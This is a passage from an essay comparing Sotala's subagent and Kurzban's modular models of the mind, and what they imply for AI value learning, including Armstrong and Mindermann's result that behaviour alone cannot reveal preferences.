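The assumption of independent draws is too simple, because subagents react to what is in the workspace. When "cook" appears there, it may trigger the fear of stoves and add votes against cooking at the next draw. Cooking would then succeed even less often than the table shows.

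Managers and firefighters work to silence the fear model, which isn't the same as avoiding danger. In Sotala's example, a robot flees the stove, and a firefighter calms it with pictures of beautiful naked robots. This sets off a fear that it will never make breakfast, and a second firefighter fixes its attention more firmly on the pictures. Once the fear of the stove has faded, the first firefighter switches off, the fear about breakfast takes over, and the robot rushes back to the stove. An observer would see the robot avoid and then approach the same stove within a few minutes, though nothing in the kitchen had changed.

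Sotala built the robot to resemble Internal Family Systems (IFS), a psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed. IFS describes "exiles", parts of the mind that hold painful memories, "managers" that keep those memories from surfacing, and "firefighters" that numb the pain when the memories surface. After a painful rejection, for example, a manager may stop someone from asking anyone out, and a firefighter may make them drink if they are rejected again. Sotala at first thought IFS was nonsense, partly because he saw no reason for evolution to produce minds that split under stress. His robot illustrates a possible reason, which is that a separate store for memories of disasters keeps the robot from forgetting them.

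### The narrator and the press secretary

After the robot acts, a self-narrative agent records something like "I, Robby the Robot, made breakfast", as if a single agent had chosen to. Sotala says it does this "for social purposes and for doing reasoning afterwards". The self-narrative agent receives only the action and the intention that came before it, not which subagents voted.

The self-narrative agent closely resembles Kurzban's press secretary. Both explain actions whose causes they have no access to, as the split-brain patient did with the shovel. But Kurzban's press secretary is an evolved specialist in reputation, so its errors should make the speaker look good, while the self-narrative agent's errors should make the person look more unified than they are, whether or not that is flattering. When a manager keeps distracting the robot from a task, for example, the narrator reaches the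 unflattering conclusion that Robby is sometimes forgetful. Kurzban could reply that forgetfulness is a better excuse than fear, and "social purposes" is vague enough for Sotala to agree. Varying the audience might distinguish the two accounts. If people blame their memory as readily in a private diary as in front of an employer, reputation is probably not the reason.

Ignorance also protects the speaker in Kurzban's account, while Sotala's narrator is ignorant because the vote is anonymous. Sotala's narrator should therefore miss creditable motives as often as shameful ones. The evidence that people avoid learning how their choices hurt others fits Kurzban better here, since an anonymous vote gives them no reason to turn down that information when it is free.

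Sotala's model better explains when people feel divided. When the subagents agree, the narrator's simplest story is a single self. If they keep pushing a person in opposite directions, a story with several characters may explain the person's behaviour better. When the radio programme *This American Life* asked people to personify their addictions, one of them already had a name for the voice, Stan, "the guy who tells me to have the extra glass of wine". However, the character also gives that person someone else to blame for the drinking.

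The origin of the parts matters more for understanding a particular person. Kurzban's modules exist because they helped our ancestors, so most people should have roughly the same ones. Sotala's robot has built-in distress sensors and a built-in ability to create subagents, but most of its subagents come from experience, and many exist only to prevent a repeat of some past pain. Two people with the same evolved equipment could therefore have very different conflicts. A conflict could also end if the memory behind it stopped being frightening.

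### Akrasia as disagreement

People often change their behaviour easily. Someone who learns that doing the chores in a different order saves time will usually switch. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala calls this coherence and asks why it sometimes fails even when a person knows that another course would be better. His answer is that "akrasia is subagent disagreement about what to do".

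Sotala explains this with a different mechanism from the robot's random draws. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help select actions. In a model by Redgrave and others, many brain systems send them bids for or against an action. A strong bid causes the basal ganglia to inhibit the competing systems, which weakens their bids further, until one action dominates. Sotala imagines someone dining in Jurassic Park. The bid for eating is the strongest until two velociraptors come through the window. The threat system's bid for running then becomes much stronger and suppresses the bid for eating.

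Sotala treats the workspace and the basal ganglia as connected, but the two mechanisms explain inconsistent behaviour differently. If the workspace selects by random draw, a person in exactly the same state may cook one evening and look at the phone the next. If the basal ganglia select by comparing bids, the same bids should produce the same action, so a change in behaviour means that some bid has changed.

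Sotala gives the example of looking at his phone when he is bored. He thinks letting his mind wander is more valuable, but the phone rewards him at once, and each reward strengthens the habit. Direct experience also counts for more than advice. Unhealthy food has tasted good every time a person has eaten it, while they may know about the harm only from reading studies. Sotala cites a proposal by Daw and colleagues that control goes to whichever system, habitual or goal-directed, has made the more reliable predictions. On this view, the midnight snacker from the refrigerator example eats because the system predicting pleasure has been more reliable than the one predicting illness. Stress shifts control further towards habits.

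Conflict also arises when protective subagents pile up. Sotala's fictional Eric grew up in a home where disagreeing was unsafe, so he developed a subagent that makes him agree to every request. When he takes on too much as an adult, a second subagent keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. Some still ask, and a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised. Eric therefore sincerely agrees to help people, avoids them, and then lets them down. His behaviour doesn't work, but it is less puzzling because each subagent limits the damage done by the one before it.

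Sotala also quotes a story from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. Minsky was getting sleepy while working on a problem, and kept himself awake by imagining that a rival was about to solve it, though the rival had never been interested in that sort of problem. Minsky thought people need such tricks because a mind in which the drive to work could switch off sleep would soon wear out its body. Kurzban attributes missing connections between modules to the resources they would require, while Minsky thinks some direct connections would have been dangerous.

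Sotala concludes that people who fail to drop a bad habit don't fully know that dropping it would be better. Some of their subsystems think so, others remain unconvinced, and the system's overall judgement is to carry on. This nearly rules out akrasia by definition, because if a person's overall judgement is whatever wins the bidding among the subsystems, nobody can act against it. Eric's exhaustion is then as much his considered view as his promises are. It is also too easy to infer a hidden objector after every failure, particularly since Sotala says that an effective manager may go entirely unnoticed. His prediction that people change easily when the benefit is quick and obvious, and with difficulty when it is remote or variable, could turn out to be false, but ordinary theories of learning predict the same thing without subagents.

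### Does dividing a person explain anything?

PJ Eby, a LessWrong contributor who helps clients with personal change, raised a similar objection in an exchange with Sotala in 2019. Eby argued that splitting a person into smaller persons explains nothing. If someone wants two incompatible things, it doesn't help to say that they contain two agents, each wanting one, because we then have to explain how those agents want and decide. Eby described exiles, managers and firefighters without agents. In this account, some experiences are so painful that people will do almost anything to keep them out of mind, and the relief they get reinforces whatever worked, from denial to a plan to be so perfect that nobody will reject them.

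Sotala replied that his subagents are not small persons. He defines an agent as anything with goals, some model of the world and a way of choosing actions, which includes even a thermostat. He compared the mind to a parliament, which we can treat as one agent, although predicting its votes requires knowing how its members make deals. He also thought that IFS, unlike simple reinforcement, predicted that people will dread losing social standing and yet keep doing things that make them lose it. In IFS, managers guard against the loss, while firefighters ignore it. Eby answered that reinforcement also predicts this behaviour, because the relief of a drink comes at once and the disgrace later.

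Eby's objection is stronger against IFS than against the robot, which does specify how subagents learn, vote and produce actions. But Sotala granted that a purely mechanical description would make the same predictions, and defended describing subagents as agents mainly because people find that easier to reason with. This is a good reason to use the word "subagent", but it isn't evidence that minds contain subagents.

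Eby's proposal is closer to Kurzban's than Sotala's is. Eby proposes a limited number of built-in mechanisms, such as those for punishing others or seeking care by showing distress, and experience determines when each one responds. In IFS, a harsh inner critic can take on a healthier role. Eby thinks the mechanism for criticism will never do anything else, but that people can change whom it targets. Eby therefore expects people who stop attacking themselves for a fault to become less critical of others with the same fault, without having to practise compassion. Researchers could test this by measuring how clients judge other people before and after therapy.

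### The evidence for Internal Family Systems

In 2019, Sotala acknowledged that he had found "conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence" for IFS, apart from a few papers with titles like "proof-of-concept" or "pilot study". He relied mainly on his own experience and that of people he knew. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2024) called IFS the "hot new psychotherapy" and observed that there is always one that does brilliantly in "those first few small studies". Such evidence is weak support for IFS as a treatment, and even weaker support for it as a theory of how the mind works.

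A large, successful trial would still not confirm the robot model. Sotala points out that people also recover from painful events by talking to a trusted friend or writing about what happened. He thinks bringing a memory into consciousness in detail lets the rest of the mind re-evaluate it, which could happen whether or not the memory belongs to a subagent. Eby likewise credited the successes of IFS to changes in memory. By the end of their exchange, Sotala wondered whether what he had been calling IFS had actually been work on memories.

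Clients' own reports are no better evidence. Some people experience their parts as characters with names and faces, while Sotala's feel more like "bodily sensations and shards of desire". In his own account, the self-narrative agent cannot observe the subagents, so a client who describes an inner manager may be confabulating just as much as one who describes a unified self. One reader of the introduction looked for inner agents and reported finding some that argued about whether they represented anything in the brain or were only a puppet show.

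Severe trauma may provide better evidence. *Subagents, trauma and rationality* opens with a statement from someone who spent over two years supporting survivors of long-term childhood trauma, and who describes creating separate agents as a standard reaction to inescapable suffering. Sotala argues that subagents are unintegrated memory networks, on a continuum from everyday procrastination to dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has several distinct identities. Even if he is right about the severe cases, procrastination may have a different cause. To place it on the same continuum, researchers would need to show that ordinary procrastinators have memories or knowledge that they can use in one state of mind but not in another.

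## What a value learner can infer from a divided mind

Suppose an AI system needs to find out whether a person wants to snack at midnight. It can ask the person, watch what they do, or have them rate descriptions of possible evenings. These three kinds of evidence would agree, apart from random error, if they came from a single agent with settled wants, but if different parts of the mind produce them, each kind should be wrong in its own way. Most of these errors follow fairly directly from Kurzban's and Sotala's models, though neither worked them out for a value learner.

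### What people say, choose and approve

In Kurzban's model, a person's statements come from the press secretary, so they should lean towards whatever makes the person look good and is hard to refute. In Sotala's model, they come from the self-narrative agent, so they should make the person sound more consistent than they are. Someone asked about snacking might exaggerate their concern for health to look good. To seem consistent, they might also leave out that they change their mind every night. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a study of language models, draws on research in economics and marketing that found people's answers similarly lean towards ideals and what is socially desirable.

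Choices come from whichever modules or subagents prevail at the time, so they are likely to give too much weight to cues that happen to be present, such as food in sight. In Sotala's voting model, minority desires also get less than their share of the actions, so a learner that counted actions would almost miss them. Someone who badly wants cake and just as badly wants to diet may do nothing, which looks the same as caring about neither.

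People can also choose the opposite of what they want. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children point to one of two trays and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats, and so receive only two, even though they understand the rule. A value learner that inferred preferences directly from these choices would conclude that the children prefer fewer treats.

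Choices can be more informative than statements. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their risk preferences to an AI agent either by stating them or through a record of their choices. On average the agent matched them better when it had the choices, and as few as two well-selected choices could be as informative as a statement. But a test of how well an agent predicts choices favours evidence from choices. If a statement expresses an ideal that the person doesn't live up to, the test counts the statement as a mistake.

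A rating is partly a statement and partly a reaction. The press secretary should be involved because someone else will see the rating, but the rater also has the thing being judged in front of them, so other modules can respond to its concrete features. Companies train AI assistants on such ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from late 2023 to compare these ratings with what the raters said they valued. First, 1,396 people scored the importance of seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as factuality and safety. Then they held several conversations where up to four language models answered the same opening prompt, and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

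Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature the researchers measured, although they hadn't asked about it in the survey. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. Cautious wording, which the researchers had chosen as a sign of safety, made almost no difference (0.05 points), even though people had rated the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100 on average.

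At least part of the apparent gap between people's words and their ratings came from poor measures. Cautious wording had almost no connection with whether people thought an answer was safe. When Chen and colleagues replaced their text measures with other participants' opinions of each model, people who gave a quality high priority did give relatively higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. The average effect was under one point, but it disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality. A value learner that relied on the text measures would mistake measurement error for hypocrisy, as if the press secretary praised safety while some other module rewarded long answers.

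Longer answers also seemed more factual to people. Someone who says they chose an answer because it was informative may be describing their impression correctly without knowing that length produced it. The researchers learned more from people's specific requests than from their general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. A preference for short answers does little for anyone's reputation, which may be why the press secretary doesn't misreport it. But with about six conversations per person, individual differences were hard to use. Personal information improved predictions of which answer people would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of people in general.

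### Opposite wants behind the same behaviour

If each source of evidence is biased, a value learner would have to learn the biases to correct for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't do this from behaviour alone.

One model describes a person as a reward function *R* paired with a planner *p*. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, *p*(*R*).

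Now take the planner −*p*, which treats every reward as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If we give it the reversed reward −*R*, the two minus signs cancel:

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

A person who wants the opposite of everything in *R*, and who makes exactly the opposite mistakes, therefore behaves identically. In the refrigerator case, this gives two ordinary explanations for the same behavior.

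| Situation | Behaviour | If the person wants to abstain | If the person wants to eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening, food out of sight | locks the refrigerator | acts on the want | guilt defeats the want |
| Midnight, refrigerator left open, food in sight | eats | temptation defeats the want | acts on the want |

The last column is the negative of the one before it. The reward changes sign, and the planner now fails when food is out of sight instead of when it is in view. An AI system that accepted the first explanation would guard the key, while one that accepted the second would tell the person to stop feeling guilty.

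Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows the whole policy. Asking doesn't help by itself either, because what a person says is also behaviour, and a press secretary might say the person wants to abstain in both cases.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. In any reasonable programming language, reversing two signs adds very little to that length, so the two snacking stories are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are simpler still. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. In another, they want exactly what they do at every moment, so they never make a mistake. Both require little more than a description of the behaviour.

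A realistic account has to include much more, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the realistic account must be complicated, and they present this as a conjecture. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on that conjecture.

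Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. People read each other's wishes fairly well, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share such assumptions.

### Can modules supply the missing assumption?

Kurzban's theory looks like a good candidate. If natural selection built the snack module to obtain food, we can rule out the possibility that the module's goal is abstinence. Kurzban didn't apply his theory to this problem, but *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes something similar, offering evolutionary psychology as an alternative to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

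A value learner can use evolved function to infer what each module is for, but not which module to serve. On Kurzban's account, selection produced both adultery and the condemnation of it. Armstrong and Mindermann also reject the idea that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Armstrong returned to the problem in 2019 with an imaginary robot that has to put an object into storage. Before it grips a block that is in the way, it plays music on a radio. The music is a mistake if the robot's program lists the radio as one way to grip the block, but it serves one of the robot's goals if the program has a separate goal of enjoyment. Looking inside the program can therefore separate two explanations that fit the same behaviour, although a programmer's label such as "enjoyment" doesn't prove much.

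Armstrong thought the robot's true goal remained underspecified even when we have its program, and could be storage, music or some mixture. He suggested looking for preferences about preferences. If another part of the robot reviewed the program and kept trying to delete the enjoyment goal, that would count in favour of storage. His follow-up, *Preferences in subpieces of hierarchical systems*, is about when we can deduce the goal of a whole system from parts that do their jobs badly. It assumes that those parts don't matter ethically in their own right, which is part of what is in dispute when the system is a person.

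A theory of modules narrows the problem, but the learner still has to decide where each module belongs. The snack module could belong to *R*, in which case the person has mixed wants, or to *p*, in which case its influence is an error. The weights in the refrigerator example are the same either way. Subagents make matters worse if the learner can't look inside the mind. Each has its own goals and its own way of pursuing them, and the learner could reverse the signs of both for each subagent separately. With ten subagents, 1,024 combinations produce the same behaviour.

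Some researchers choose a division of the mind and build a model on it. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled users of online platforms as having an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and showed that maximising the time people spend on a platform can leave them worse off. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) uses a similar division, in which a rational "system 2" decides whether to engage with a recommendation and an impulsive "system 1" decides for how long. Suppose one video is worth 1 to the user and keeps them watching for 20 minutes on average, while another is worth 2 and keeps them watching for 5. A platform that learns from viewing time will recommend the first. The paper's question is how far ahead users must think to steer the platform towards what they want.

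The normative assumption here is that the decision to start is rational. This may often be reasonable for videos, but it fails for the midnight snacker, whose lapse is opening the refrigerator, and probably for many people who open an app without meaning to.

Another approach is to train people to judge in the way the model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where an AI learns a reward function from people's judgements. The researchers trained people to judge behaviour by a particular rule, such as how far it falls short of the best behaviour available, and then collected their judgements in a different task. The reward functions learned from these judgements led to near-optimal performance more often than those learned from untrained people. This works when researchers know what good performance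 is. Nobody knows what good performance is for snacking, and training people to judge it by a rule could give them an answer they didn't have before.

### Scattered values and inner negotiation

Alexey Turchin, who writes about AI safety, argued in 2019 that human values don't exist as such. In his view they are useful descriptions, and several can fit the same person, just as a mountain with three summits can count as one mountain or three. He cited a 1973 experiment in which seminary students on their way to give a sermon came across a man lying in their path. About 10% of those in a hurry helped him, compared with 63% of those with time to spare.

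The experiment shows that people's values predict their behaviour badly, but it doesn't show that people have no values. As one of Turchin's readers pointed out, we can be confident that almost nobody wants to be injured or to see a loved one die, and an AI system could act on that without a complete theory of anyone's values.

Sotala shares much of Turchin's doubt, but in his 2016 paper he proposed that values are concepts people have come to associate with reward, and that the feelings attached to those concepts at least partly encode their worth. A learner could map the concepts and feelings, then predict how the person would resolve a contradiction by thinking it over. Sotala admitted that this didn't fully explain inner conflict. He said it needed to be combined with models of separate modules for short-term and long-term reward, and cited Kurzban for them. That citation makes it more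 likely that Kurzban influenced the series that began three years later, though it doesn't prove it.

In 2019 Sotala wrote that human values are spread over "disparate models held by different subagents". He thinks these models mostly concern experiences, such as feeling loved, and that people use knowledge of the outside world to get those experiences. On this view, the purpose of ethics for an individual is to find principles that all of their subagents can broadly accept. Fear or sexual arousal temporarily gives some subagents more influence, so the principles also need to stop those subagents from doing things that the others will immediately undo. Sotala therefore doesn't expect ethics to produce a general ranking of possible worlds.

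He has also said that nothing in the mind converts every value into a common currency. A jumble of processes settles conflicts, and a value learner would have to learn those processes as well as the wants. It would also have to tell a fair agreement from a temporary victory. The evening coalition imposed the refrigerator lock while the food was out of sight, and the snack module never accepted it, so a learner could mistake the lock for a principle. A rule that allowed dessert at eight and nothing afterwards would be closer to the fair agreement Sotala describes.

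In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) gives a mathematical argument for modelling a person as a committee. Economists usually represent consistent preferences with a single utility scale. Wentworth imagines someone who will not swap pepperoni pizza for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. An indifferent person would swap freely, so no single scale fits these preferences. A committee does fit them if one member wants more pepperoni, another wants more mushrooms, and any change needs both votes. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite set of options. A value learner should then expect to find several utility scales in a person instead of one.

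Each member of Wentworth's committee has a veto, which explains why people stay as they are. Sotala's subagents can instead outvote one another, which is how a person ends up eating food they meant to avoid.

Wentworth later changed his mind, persuaded by Nate Soares. In *Why Not Subagents?*, two people share a pizza and each can veto a change.

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
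| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each agrees in advance to give up his veto with some probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They then sometimes get pepperoni when they would have had mushroom, and each gains a point. Wentworth concludes that subagents have a reason to make such contracts until they behave like a single agent with one utility scale. One critic replied that a system can avoid wasteful choices without doing this, if it follows a suitable rule for making decisions over time.

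If Wentworth's argument is right, people probably remain divided because their parts can't make binding contracts. Nothing holds the midnight self to what the evening self agreed, so people buy refrigerator locks. An AI assistant could enforce these bargains much better than a lock does. But the terms would depend on which parts were strongest when the bargain was made, and the assistant could make a bad bargain permanent.

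### Whether professed ideals are real values

An enforced bargain would favor the parts of the mind that can speak for themselves. Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) illustrates this problem with a toy model. An unconscious "master" wants health, sex, status and power, while a conscious "slave" controls what the person says and does. The master rewards and punishes the slave with pleasure and pain, and can also change what it cares about. The slave may love number theory while mathematics brings status, then suddenly decide that politics matters more. It sincerely denies seeking status because it doesn't know about the master. The slave resembles Kurzban's press secretary, except that it also controls the person's actions.

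Dai saw three ways an AI could decide whose preferences to extract. The AI could treat the person as one agent, which makes the master's goals the real ones and treats the slave's ideals only as means to them. It could serve only the slave, or look for a compromise. He found none of these options satisfactory.

The best reason to count the slave's ideals, or the press secretary's, is that people hold them sincerely. Dai considered the possibility that only the conscious part of the mind matters morally. A suspicious origin doesn't make a value fake. One of Dai's readers noted that chance largely determines whom we fall in love with, yet we love them for their own sake. If Funkhouser is right that socially useful beliefs are full beliefs, professed ideals can also change what people do.

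Dai objected that the slave's values keep changing, so the result would depend on when the AI asked. Kurzban's account of hypocrisy suggests a more practical danger, though he didn't apply it to AI. If people condemn adultery partly because they benefit when others abstain, their condemnation reflects how they want others to behave. A value learner that took the condemnation literally and had the power to enforce it would hold everyone to a rule that many of them never meant to follow.

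It seems reasonable to give an ideal more weight when a person makes sacrifices for it and nobody is watching. Someone who lives alone and locks the refrigerator, for example, isn't doing it to impress anyone. This test doesn't settle what to infer about people who are generous when they know how their choices affect others, but selfish when they can avoid finding out. Whether an AI observed generosity or selfishness would depend on whether it told them the facts. The informed choice is probably the better guide to their values, because people who didn't care about others would have no reason to act differently once they knew. But they also chose not to know, and an AI that always informed them would be overriding that choice.
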